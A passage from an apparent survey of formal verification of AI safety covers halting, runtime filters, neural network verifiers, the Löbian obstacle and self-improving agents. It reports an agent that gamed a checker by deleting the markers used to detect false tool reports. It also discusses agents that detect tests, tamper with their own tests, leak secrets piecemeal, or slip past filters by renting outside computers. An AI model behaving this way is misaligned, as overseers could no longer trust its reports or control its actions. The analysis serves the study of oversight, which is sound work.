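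The paper's general proposal is to build systems from operations already proved aligned, which requires ways of combining them that preserve alignment. This works well for halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network takes a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers must halt. Alignment is harder to preserve. A program that reads a confidential file and a program that posts its input on a public website may each be acceptable, but passing the first program's output to the second publishes the file. The paper assumes operations that preserve alignment, and someone would have to find them for each specification.

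If a network always halts and its input has a fixed length of *L* bits, a tester can run it on all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs and apply the judge to each output. Alignment is then decidable, though Melo and colleagues concede that the check is intractable. A network that reads just five 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>160</sup> possible inputs, or about 10<sup>48</sup>. Melo and colleagues suggest checking whole regions of inputs on which the network behaves like a single linear function, but the number of regions can also grow exponentially with the size of the network.

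Melo and colleagues write that ensuring the decidability of halting also makes other properties decidable, but this is not true if inputs can be of any length. For example, a program could read a number *k* and misbehave if an arbitrary program *M* halts within *k* steps. The first program always halts, but its safety is undecidable for the same reason that the delayed-harm agent's safety is.

A less demanding method leaves the network unverified and adds a runtime filter. The filter applies the judge to each output and replaces any that fails with a substitute that passes. The combined system is aligned by construction, whatever the network's weights are, as long as the network halts. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the substitutes may make the system less accurate, and that the main difficulty is defining the judge.

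Loops can break the guarantee. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it produces a special end token, which might never happen, so developers cap the number of tokens. But an agent calls the model repeatedly, so it can run forever even if every call halts. A judge that evaluates only the agent's final output may then never receive one. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. There should be few enough final states, perhaps 2<sup>5</sup>, for specialists to examine each one. Alternatively, the agent's objective could include a penalty for running too long that exceeds any reward it could earn. This is a much weaker safeguard than the counter, because it only gives the agent a reason to stop.

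Halting seems less important for filters than the paper suggests. Like the ethical governors mentioned earlier, a filter can judge one action at a time, so each cycle has to finish but the whole run does not. It must also consider past actions, since an agent could leak a secret one letter at a time. The counter is more useful to a verifier, which no longer has to look infinitely far ahead. But it also limits how long a task can take, and restarting the agent with its memory intact restores the loop.

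### One machine or all of them

Gumbau Mezquita replies that restricting AI to finite, halting machines only moves the difficulty elsewhere. The reply uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about finite structures, which are finite sets of objects with relations between them, such as towns and the roads that join them. A sentence of first-order logic, such as "every town has a road to some other town", can be true in some structures and false in others. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures.

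The proof again relies on the halting problem. For any Turing machine *M*, a logician can write a sentence that describes a complete record of *M*'s run, in which the first row shows the starting tape, each later row follows from the previous one by *M*'s rules, and *M* halts in some row. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence if and only if *M* halts. An algorithm that could tell whether the sentence's negation is true in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem.

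Gumbau Mezquita infers that certifying one fixed machine as safe is decidable, but certifying safety across all possible finite hardware is not. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an advanced agent needs the broader certificate because it could modify itself into any of these configurations.

A certificate for a deployed agent doesn't have to be that broad. The agent runs on particular computers, and even a limit such as a trillion times all the memory on Earth leaves only finitely many configurations, which an algorithm could in principle search exhaustively. If the agent rewrites its code within one computer, it only changes what is in memory, so a search through that computer's states already covers the result. Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies only when there is no limit on size. Even then, it doesn't rule out proving particular sentences for every size, just as the proof about the four-line factoring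 program covers numbers of any length.

Gumbau Mezquita's other argument concerns a single machine and is stronger. P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>. PSPACE is the class of problems that some algorithm solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is PSPACE-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe, but no one has proved, that P ≠ PSPACE, which would mean that no PSPACE-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

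The paper argues that checking an agent on a fixed machine is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. It assumes, with little support, that specifications for advanced agents need an especially expressive logic. The conclusion does not depend on this assumption, because deciding whether a program with *n* bits of memory can ever reach a forbidden state is already PSPACE-hard.

Gumbau Mezquita also claims that if P ≠ PSPACE, some specifications have no sub-exponential checking procedure. This does not follow, because P ≠ PSPACE rules out only polynomial-time procedures, and many running times lie between polynomial and exponential. For example, 2<sup>√*n*</sup> eventually exceeds every polynomial, but for *n* = 10,000 it is 2<sup>100</sup>, while 2<sup>*n*</sup> is 2<sup>10,000</sup>. Ruling out all sub-exponential procedures requires a stronger assumption.

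The paper also concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast all at once, which does follow if P ≠ PSPACE. But this result doesn't affect type checkers and proof-carrying code, because they already give up completeness.

### Why neural networks are hard to verify

Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying neural networks built from ReLU, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) recount in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Here a solution is an input on which the network violates its specification, and checking it means running the network. An NP-complete problem is as hard as any in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield polynomial-time algorithms for every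 problem in NP.

The proof translates a problem called 3-SAT into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "*A* or not *B* or *C*", and the problem is to find out whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark that uses a similar translation. A simple version works like this:

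- Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false.
- Each clause becomes one neuron. For the clause above, it computes ReLU(1 − *A* − (1 − *B*) − *C*), which is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.
- Two more neurons for each variable *x* compute ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1), which is 0 if *x* is exactly 0 or 1, and positive in between.

The network's output is the sum of all these values. It reaches 0 on some input if and only if some choice makes every clause true. A verifier that could always tell quickly whether the output stays positive would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

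### Bounds for a network with two neurons

Most current verifiers use bound propagation. Its simplest form is the range calculation described in the previous section, and other forms give tighter bounds. For example, suppose a network takes an input *x* between −2 and 2. Its two neurons compute *a* = ReLU(*x*) and *b* = ReLU(*x* − 1), and its output is *a* − 2*b*. The specification is that the output never exceeds 1.2. The network meets it, since the output peaks at 1 when *x* = 1, but a verifier has to prove this without trying every *x*.

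Taken separately, *a* is between 0 and 2 and *b* is between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2. This bound is too loose, because no input makes *a* equal to 2 while *b* is 0.

A method called CROWN keeps track of how both neurons depend on *x* by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. On this range, *a* is never above *x*/2 + 1, and *b* is never below (*x* − 1)/4. The output is therefore at most

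*x*/2 + 1 − 2(*x* − 1)/4 = 1.5.

This is tighter but still does not prove the specification, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is negative, both neurons are 0 and so is the output. Otherwise *a* is exactly *x*, and *b* is at least (*x* − 1)/2, so the output is at most *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. The output is below 1.2 in both cases, which completes the proof.

The method is sound but incomplete without splitting. Splitting makes it complete, because fixing whether each neuron is zero or positive leaves an easy linear problem, but *N* neurons can require up to 2<sup>*N*</sup> cases. Depth also matters a great deal if a verifier uses separate ranges. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used separate ranges for some intermediate bounds to spread the work over two processors. Their final bounds differed from CROWN's by about 4 to 6 in a four-layer network and by about 750 to 790 in a six-layer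 one.

### What verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is the annual competition for these tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, written over two months by an AI coding agent working for two researchers, settled 3,108 with no recorded errors. Another tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and an early prototype gave 955, so an implementation can be unsound even when its method is sound on paper.

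Ladner and colleagues describe networks that range from 100 parameters (weights and similar settings) to 138 million. What the verifiers try to prove about them also varies:

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | Holds for every state in a bounded space of two to six dimensions |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice obeys set rules over ranges of five inputs |
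| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label stays the same if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Label stays the same if some or all pixels change slightly |

The 94% figure comes from problems that people sized to fit a competition's time limits, so it doesn't estimate how often verification would succeed on networks in general use. The vision transformers, for example, have only two or three layers and label about 60% of images correctly. The properties checked on the largest networks are also local. A proof that small changes to one photograph don't alter its label doesn't cover other photographs or show that the label is right.

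Language models are much harder to verify, partly because the large ones have billions of parameters. They are also transformers, which use attention, a calculation that determines how much each token affects the others. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, which makes tight bounds harder to find. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) calls transformer verification underexplored and says that its own method, which covers small changes to the numbers that represent words, may have limited practical relevance for text.

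The number of inputs is another obstacle. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a black-box verifier may have to try every text up to the maximum length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> texts of just 20 tokens. The paper concludes that practical verification needs inputs whose structure a verifier can describe compactly. Verification would also need a formal specification of acceptable text, which is much harder to write than a specification such as "the label stays the same".

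### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

An explanation of how a network works could make a proof much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single layer, to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks turned out to pay far more attention to larger numbers and then copy the number they attended to. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy:

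| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's components separately | 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further loses much more, because the explanation does not fit the weights perfectly. Each component contains some apparent noise, and since nobody knows how the noise in different components combines, a proof has to cover the worst combination. Gross and colleagues found that these worst cases quickly add up even when the actual noise is small, which they identify as a key challenge for the method. Deeper networks have more components across which the worst cases can add up.

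These are also bounds on average accuracy, so they don't guarantee that the network never violates a specification. Running the networks on every input showed that they make mistakes on about one in 1,250.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two further studies that use compact proofs, by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. Related work uses larger models but proves narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about a single input to bounded sets of similar inputs, such as paraphrases, in small pretrained language models.

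In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified part of a language model the size of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. That part chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The proof covers 1,280 prompts and took about a minute to check. It also shows that the choice stays the same under any sufficiently small change to the model's final internal state. But attempts to find a verifiable part in the trained model had failed, so Somani first had to remove a standard component from the network, replace some of its attention mechanisms with short programs, and adjust how those programs connected to the rest. For a nearly identical task with brackets, the extracted part was exactly right only when it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads, the units that carry out attention.

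### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Proving that a problem is NP-complete does not prove that solving it takes exponential time. Even if P ≠ NP, which is unproved, 3-SAT could have an algorithm that is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. Vorobyov and Ilyushin write that a complete verifier "must use worst-case exponential" search, but this requires a further assumption, usually the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant *c* > 0 such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with *n* variables in 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps.

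In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new algorithms take 2<sup>*O*(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))</sup> steps. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, so it eventually falls below *cn* for every positive *c*. Hardness results that relied on the hypothesis no longer have that support, including any claim based on it that complete verification of a network with *N* neurons must take 2<sup>*cN*</sup> steps in the worst case.

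The theoretical limit on verification has changed very little. Complete verification is still NP-hard, because the proof rests only on translations such as the one from 3-SAT to ReLU networks, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Brunner and colleagues also show that many of the lost results hold in a slightly weaker form under an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. Its 3-SAT version states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2<sup>*n*<sup>1−ε</sup></sup> steps for any ε > 0, and the new algorithms are consistent with it. The translation from 3-SAT uses one neuron per clause and two per variable. By their method, if the older hypothesis is true, no complete verifier can handle every network with *N* neurons in 2<sup>*N*<sup>0.99</sup></sup> steps.

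The new algorithms also don't make verifiers faster. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) explains that a faster algorithm for 3-SAT speeds up other problems mainly when they can be translated into formulas whose size is proportional to the original problem. For some other problems, *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) finds that natural formulas with about *n* log *n* variables are already too large to benefit. The obvious formula for a network is larger still, because it has to describe every multiplication, and *N* neurons can have around *N*<sup>2</sup> weights. Going through up to 2<sup>*N*</sup> cases, as existing verifiers do, would be quicker than running the new algorithms on that formula.

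The gain also appears only at input sizes that will never occur. Majdoddin (2026) estimates in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that even an improved version would overtake the best existing general 3-SAT algorithms only at about 2<sup>8,600,000,000</sup> variables.

### Worst cases and systems designed for checking

If P ≠ NP, every complete verifier is slow on some networks. As with Rice's theorem, this does not imply that there is a single network on which every verifier is slow. The networks that encode 3-SAT formulas are hard to verify because a hard problem was built into them.

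Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. ReluSplitter, a tool in the 2026 competition, rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing its behavior. Designers can also choose networks that are easier to verify, such as the two-level lattice networks used in another benchmark, for which fast specialized verifiers exist. Developers can also reward a network during training for having tight bounds.

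Designing a network for verification has drawbacks, though. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained with state-of-the-art methods for making proofs possible. One that had to withstand the larger pixel changes labelled 57% of images correctly in a test with ten categories, and had a proof of robustness for 35%. Even on these six networks, the best verifier failed to settle about 5% of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each. In Somani's work, too, the checkable part had to be built, and it covered one small task. No one has shown that a network with the abilities of an advanced agent can be made checkable in this way, but the complexity results do not rule it out.

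A runtime filter avoids the question because the proof that it works does not involve the network's weights. The proof has to show that the system cuts the network off after a fixed time, that the judge always returns a verdict, and that no action reaches the outside world without one. The code that does this can be simple. The judge is the hard part, because it has to recognize harmful actions from whatever information the system has about the world.

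## Agents that change themselves or build successors

The proofs described so far are about a fixed program, but an advanced agent may learn, rewrite its own code, or build another agent. Such proofs can still apply to an agent that learns. In Jilk's model, every action depends on the whole history, so a learning agent is still a single program, and a proof about that program covers whatever the agent learns later. But the proof has to cover the learning procedure on every possible history, which Jilk considers a particularly high burden. A proof about the agent's current weights is easier to find, but it no longer applies once the weights change.

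Much the same is true of an agent that rewrites its own code. The original code determines how the agent will rewrite itself after each history, so a single proof could in principle cover all later versions. If people can't find such a proof, they need a way to decide which changes and successors to allow.

### Rules about successors

An agent could obey a specification and still build a successor that violates it. To rule this out, the set *G* of acceptable histories must exclude any in which the agent builds a successor whose own history will fall outside *G*. Jilk argues that this makes *G* undecidable. A checker could approve a successor only by deciding whether it will always behave acceptably, and no algorithm can decide this for every program. An undecidable *G* is a worse problem than an agent that can't be verified, because a runtime filter can enforce *G* only if an algorithm can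 tell which histories are in it.

(Jilk's own derivation relies on a textbook result about whether a machine can *recognize* the histories in *G*. A good successor only has to stay within *G*, but Jilk's main theorem, with the repairs described earlier, leads to the same conclusion.)

The argument assumes that *G* permits every good successor. Narrower rules like "build no successors" and "build only programs on this list" are both decidable. Jilk suggests a more useful rule, that every successor must send its actions through the same filter as the original agent. The filter then doesn't have to predict what the successor will do.

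Jilk mentions two drawbacks. The successor must have the same kinds of inputs and outputs as the original, with the same meanings, because the filter's rules refer to them. A filter for an agent that sends emails would be no use on a robot arm. It is also unclear whether an algorithm can always tell if a series of actions amounts to installing the filter. Engineers could avoid this problem by letting the agent start successors only through a launcher that adds the filter, though an agent that can rent a computer elsewhere might bypass the launcher.

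### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

An agent could instead judge its successors by proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it finds a proof, in a formal system *F*, that the action is safe. It could build a successor that follows the same rule with the same *F* but runs faster. To approve this successor, it would have to prove that everything the successor does will be safe. The obvious argument is:

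1. The successor takes an action only if *F* proves that the action is safe.
2. If *F* proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes is safe.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. But *F* cannot prove step 2 for all actions, even though the agent already relies on *F* for its own decisions. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955: if *F* proves the statement "if *F* proves *S*, then *S* is true", then *F* also proves *S*. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains this as meaning that a proof system can establish its own reliability about a statement only when it can already prove that statement.

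Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, according to which no consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose *F* proves "if *F* proves *S*, then *S* is true".
2. Add "*S* is false" to *F* as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that *F* does not prove *S*.
3. *F* proves *S* exactly when adding "*S* is false" leads to a contradiction. The enlarged system has therefore proved that it is itself free of contradictions.
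4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do this. So "*S* is false" does lead to a contradiction, and *F* proves *S*.

Suppose *F* can prove that an action is unsafe. If *F* could also prove step 2 of the agent's argument for this action, then by Löb's theorem it would prove that the action is safe, and *F* would contradict itself. A consistent *F* therefore cannot prove that everything a successor might do based on *F*'s proofs is safe. The problem also arises when an existing agent modifies itself. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, notes that an agent cannot even affirm that its reasoning before a modification was sound.

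An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system *F* if its own system consists of *F* plus the axiom that everything *F* proves is true. But as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) recounts, each agent in such a chain must use a weaker system than its predecessor. A chain that starts with ten layers of such axioms runs out of them after ten successors.

This obstacle limits progress more than safety, because an agent that cannot find the proof it needs doesn't build the successor. People who accept that *F* proves only true statements can still conclude that the agent and its successor are both safe, since both act only on *F*'s proofs. They could therefore write a rule that lets the agent build any successor whose code contains the same restriction, much like Jilk's rule about filters. This works only for successors in which the restriction is easy to recognize.

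### Ways around the obstacle

Weaver proposes making the successor an assistant that only looks for proofs, while the original agent decides what to do. If the assistant hands over each proof in full, the original agent can check it and doesn't need to trust the assistant in general. But the original agent remains a bottleneck, since every action still has to go through it. Weaver suggests that the equivalent for a self-modifying agent may be a restriction on which parts of its code it can rewrite.

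Another option is to weaken what agents believe about their own beliefs. Löb's theorem requires, among other things, that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) constructs a logic in which this does not follow, so Löb's theorem cannot be derived. Ordinary formal systems meet the requirement because they can verify their own proofs, so this option only suits agents whose beliefs are not the theorems of such a system.

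Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the problem altogether. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) develops this into a theorem. In the paper, a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. The theorem covers agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility, judged by their beliefs before they made any observations. Under five assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Roughly, a modification only forces some choice that the agent would otherwise make later. If the agent expects its later choice to be at least as good as any forced one, it expects to gain nothing from the modification.

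The theorem makes strong assumptions. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also be able to tell how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They describe even the improved theorems they hope for as "woefully unrealistic". The theorem also doesn't address whether the properties an agent keeps are good, so an agent with harmful goals could tile just as well.

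*Formalizing the presumption of independence* discusses procedures that estimate quantities from arguments weaker than proofs. It suggests that such a procedure could plausibly trust itself, since Löb's theorem does not seem to apply. But later arguments can overturn the procedure's estimates, so this trust would not be a guarantee.

### Whether safety survives the next change

The Löbian obstacle concerns what an agent can prove about its successors. Gumbau Mezquita asks what anyone can work out by algorithm. The paper defines a transition operator as an algorithm that takes the text of any program and returns the text of its next version. Safety is a semantic property, and the theorem assumes that:

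- programs that compute the same function have next versions that also compute the same function;
- the silent program, which never returns anything, is unsafe, and so is its next version;
- at least one safe program has an unsafe next version.

Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its next version will have the same status, safe or unsafe.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status. By the first assumption, this property depends only on the function a program computes, so it is semantic. It is also non-trivial, because the silent program has it and a safe program with an unsafe next version lacks it. The argument works for any operator that meets the first assumption, keeps the status of some programs and changes the status of others, so the silent program doesn't have to be unsafe.

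Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can decide whether a program known to be safe will still be safe in its next version. The paper concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute, and that such systems are no longer general.

Neither claim follows. An operator that replaces every program with the same unsafe program meets all three assumptions. A program's status then stays the same exactly when the program was already unsafe, and whether it was unsafe is undecidable by Rice's theorem. But anyone who knows that a program is safe also knows that its next version won't be, so the only difficulty is in judging the current version. The paper's own example of an operator has the same defect. In that example, a program is safe if it returns an answer for every input, but its next version never answers any input except 0, so no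 next version is ever safe.

With the operator that always returns the same program, the system stops changing after one step, so this does not yet refute the claim about systems that keep changing. A different operator does. Let a program be safe if it answers every input with an even number, and let the next version of a program *x* be:

```
on input y:
    if x answers 0 on input 0: return 1
    otherwise: return x's answer on y, plus 2
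```

This operator also meets the three assumptions. The silent program stays silent. The program that always answers 0 is safe, but its next version always answers 1. If people know that *x* is safe, they can find out whether its next version is safe by running *x* once on the input 0. A program that always answers 2 becomes one that always answers 4, then 6, then 8. It never stops changing, and a short proof shows that every version is safe.

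Repairing the claim requires restricting it to programs already known to be safe and choosing an operator that makes their future hard to predict. Suppose the first condition above becomes "if *x* answers 0 on any input from 0 to *y*". Take any program *M*, and let *x* answer 0 on each input *z* for which *M* stops within *z* steps, and 2 on all other inputs. We know *x* is safe because 0 and 2 are both even. But its next version is safe only if *M* never stops, so no algorithm can predict for every *M* whether that version is safe.

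The repaired claim is true, but it is about an operator designed to be unpredictable. To apply it to advanced agents, one would have to show that they change in a similar way and that developers couldn't choose a more predictable way. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply if developers restrict the operator to a small, fixed set of changes, but adds that this reduces the capacity for self-improvement.

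People can also wait until the new version exists and try to verify it like any other program, rather than predict the change in advance. Gumbau Mezquita points out that if the new version starts running before the check is complete, it acts without a certificate for a time. Keeping the old version running until the check is complete avoids this, but a slow check then delays every improvement.

### Supervisors and finite tests

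Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AI system verify each new version of the first leads to a regress. A supervisor must itself be general to judge a general agent, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on. The theorem assumes that every supervisor also modifies itself by an operator of the kind described above. It concludes that nobody can certify that any of them will keep working correctly, so every finite chain of supervisors ends with an uncertified one.

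The paper argues that supervisors must be able to represent everything the agent might do, but gives no reason why they must modify themselves. A proof checker need not do either. It is a fixed program that people can verify once, so the tower of supervisors ends at its first level, subject to the remaining doubts about proof checkers discussed earlier. Even if supervisors do modify themselves, the theorem does not rule out certifying the particular supervisor at the top.

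Gumbau Mezquita's evasion theorem covers checkers that test a changing system on finitely many inputs at each stage and approve it if it behaves correctly on all of them. The inputs can vary from stage to stage, but an algorithm fixes them in advance. For every such checker, there is a system that is never safe but that the checker approves at every stage. At each stage, this system behaves correctly on the inputs the checker will test and incorrectly on all others.

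This is a sharper form of the familiar limits of testing, and an agent that recognizes tests comes close to the construction. The paper also claims that any verifier that finishes in finite time can inspect only a limited part of a program's behaviour, but this is true only of verifiers that never look at the code. A proof like the one about the factoring program has no such limit. The theorem also doesn't cover random tests, because the system cannot be built around inputs that nobody has chosen yet. A system that misbehaved on nearly every untested input would soon fail a random test, though one that misbehaved on a single rare input might not.

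### Permitting only changes that carry a proof

If a fixed checker can verify proofs about new versions, developers can let an agent make only those changes that come with one. The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, first described in 2003. Its initial software contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function that states its goal. According to *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), it then works as follows:

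1. A proof searcher systematically generates pairs that consist of a program and a possible proof.
2. It continues until it finds a valid proof that rewriting the machine's software with the program will increase utility.
3. The machine makes the change, which may replace any part of its code, including the proof searcher.

The proof must also show that making the change now is better than continuing to search for others. Schmidhuber concludes that each change is globally optimal, not just locally optimal.

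This guarantee is about utility as the designers defined it. If the utility function leaves out some kind of harm, the machine could make a provably useful change that causes that harm. To guarantee safety, the designers would have to require a proof that every new version meets a safety specification. The guarantee also depends on the axioms. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that agents based on proof must assume a prior distribution over environments, and that even to learn from experience, they must assume their memory is reliable. The Löbian obstacle can also arise if a new proof searcher is useful only because the proofs it will find are true.

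The machine also misses improvements. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no algorithm can accept every update that is an improvement and reject every other. The proof uses an update that runs the algorithm on the update's own code and then behaves so that the verdict is wrong, much like Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's robot. Letting the algorithm make random choices does not help if its error rate must stay below a fixed limit.

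A gate that accepts only proved improvements never accepts a bad update, as long as its proof system is sound. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must also miss infinitely many good updates. In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it stops and returns 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. No algorithm can list every true improvement, because an update is an improvement only if the current program scores 0, and some programs score 0 by running forever. But an algorithm could list every update that the gate accepts by going through all possible proofs. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to that list would make it complete, which is impossible.

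In this example, the gate misses a real improvement only when the current program scores 0 but nobody can prove it. If the gate can prove that the current program scores 0, it can accept every real improvement, because running the new program until it returns 1 proves that the new program scores 1. A gate that checks for safety instead misses new versions that are safe but not provably safe. As with fixed programs, though, the more serious loss is probably of useful changes whose proofs exist but are too hard to find. For a large neural network, that could be nearly all useful changes.

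A less demanding kind of proof may be enough for small changes. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) uses a bound on how much a network's behaviour can change when its parameters change by a given amount. If the current version is safe by some margin, the bound implies that every sufficiently small change is safe too. Scrivens tested this on GPT-2 with 147,456 adjustable parameters. The check accepted about 35% of safe changes and no unsafe ones, but its guarantee relied on an estimated bound. A proven bound was available only for up to 17,408 parameters.

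### Replacing proofs with tests

In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, which drops the requirement to prove that a change is beneficial, because such a proof is impossible in practice for most changes. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, all built around a language model whose weights stay fixed. It repeatedly picks an agent from the archive and has that agent modify its own code, such as its tools for editing files. If the new agent still works, the system tests it on a benchmark and adds it to the archive. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, which consists of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

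These gains come with no guarantee, and a benchmark can reward the wrong change. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to try to make agents less likely to report falsely that they had run a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring code used to detect false reports.

Later systems change how the tests guide the search. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to how well it can improve itself, so they judge an agent by its descendants' scores instead.

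Other designs add statistical guarantees. *SGM* (2025) proposes a statistical Gödel machine, which sets a limit *δ* on the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement. Before testing the *k*th change, the machine assigns it a share *α<sub>k</sub>* of the limit, and the shares add up to no more than *δ*. If the *k*th test wrongly accepts a change with probability at most *α<sub>k</sub>*, the probability of even one wrong acceptance is at most *δ*, however many changes the machine tries.

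The extra testing this requires is modest. Suppose the aim is to show that each new version's failure rate is below some *r*, *δ* is 1%, and the shares are proportional to 1/*k*². The thousandth change then needs about four times as much failure-free testing as a single change at 99% confidence, by the formula *t* = −ln(*a*)/*r*. But for the very low failure rates in the earlier table, even a single test was already impractical.

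Scrivens proves that a gate that sorts changes by statistical evidence cannot, under most schedules, accept infinitely many good changes while keeping its total risk finite. The theorem applies only to gates that never improve their evidence, and *SGM* can use more tests as the number of changes grows. In the paper's main example, a system proposes a million changes and the gate may wrongly accept about one. If the gate's scores for good changes are on average only one standard deviation higher than its scores for bad ones, it can accept at most about 87 good changes, compared with 500,000 for a gate based on proofs. Averaging 36 independent measurements, each as accurate as the first, would increase the gap to six standard deviations and let the gate accept about 89% of good changes at the same risk.

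In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) applies statistical gates to coding agents. Each agent can change a small add-on to its language model and the software around the model, but not the model itself. On 52 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the full set of mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. Both the gains and the test are small. Sengupta also notes that such gates can only select among behaviours that the fixed model already produces.

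Even a perfect gate can let a system get worse if the score it protects doesn't measure what people care about. Moser and colleagues give an example in which every accepted change raises the benchmark score but lowers true performance. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a time limit. The first version solves all 100, but too slowly to score any points. Each new version solves one more task within the limit and stops solving another task altogether. After 50 changes, the benchmark score has risen from 0 to 50, while the number of tasks the system can solve has fallen from 100 to 50. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

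The risk is greater if an agent can change the tests. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that better scores may then reflect easier tests. A test can also go out of date without tampering. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reports that in a system called SEAR, one saved verifier was wrong about 91% of the later trials it passed. The paper recommends that no modifiable component both propose and judge the same change.

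*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent that can freely alter how it learns may reach a state in which human feedback no longer has the intended effect. Stopping the agent would then have to depend on something it cannot alter.

Some existing guarantees have this form. The seL4 proof assumes nothing about the programs that run on top of the kernel, so it still holds when one of them rewrites itself. If the kernel denies an agent write access to the memory that holds its filter, the agent cannot overwrite the filter directly, however much it changes itself. The proof does not cover cases where an agent persuades a technician to install a different kernel.

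## Proving things about harm in the physical world

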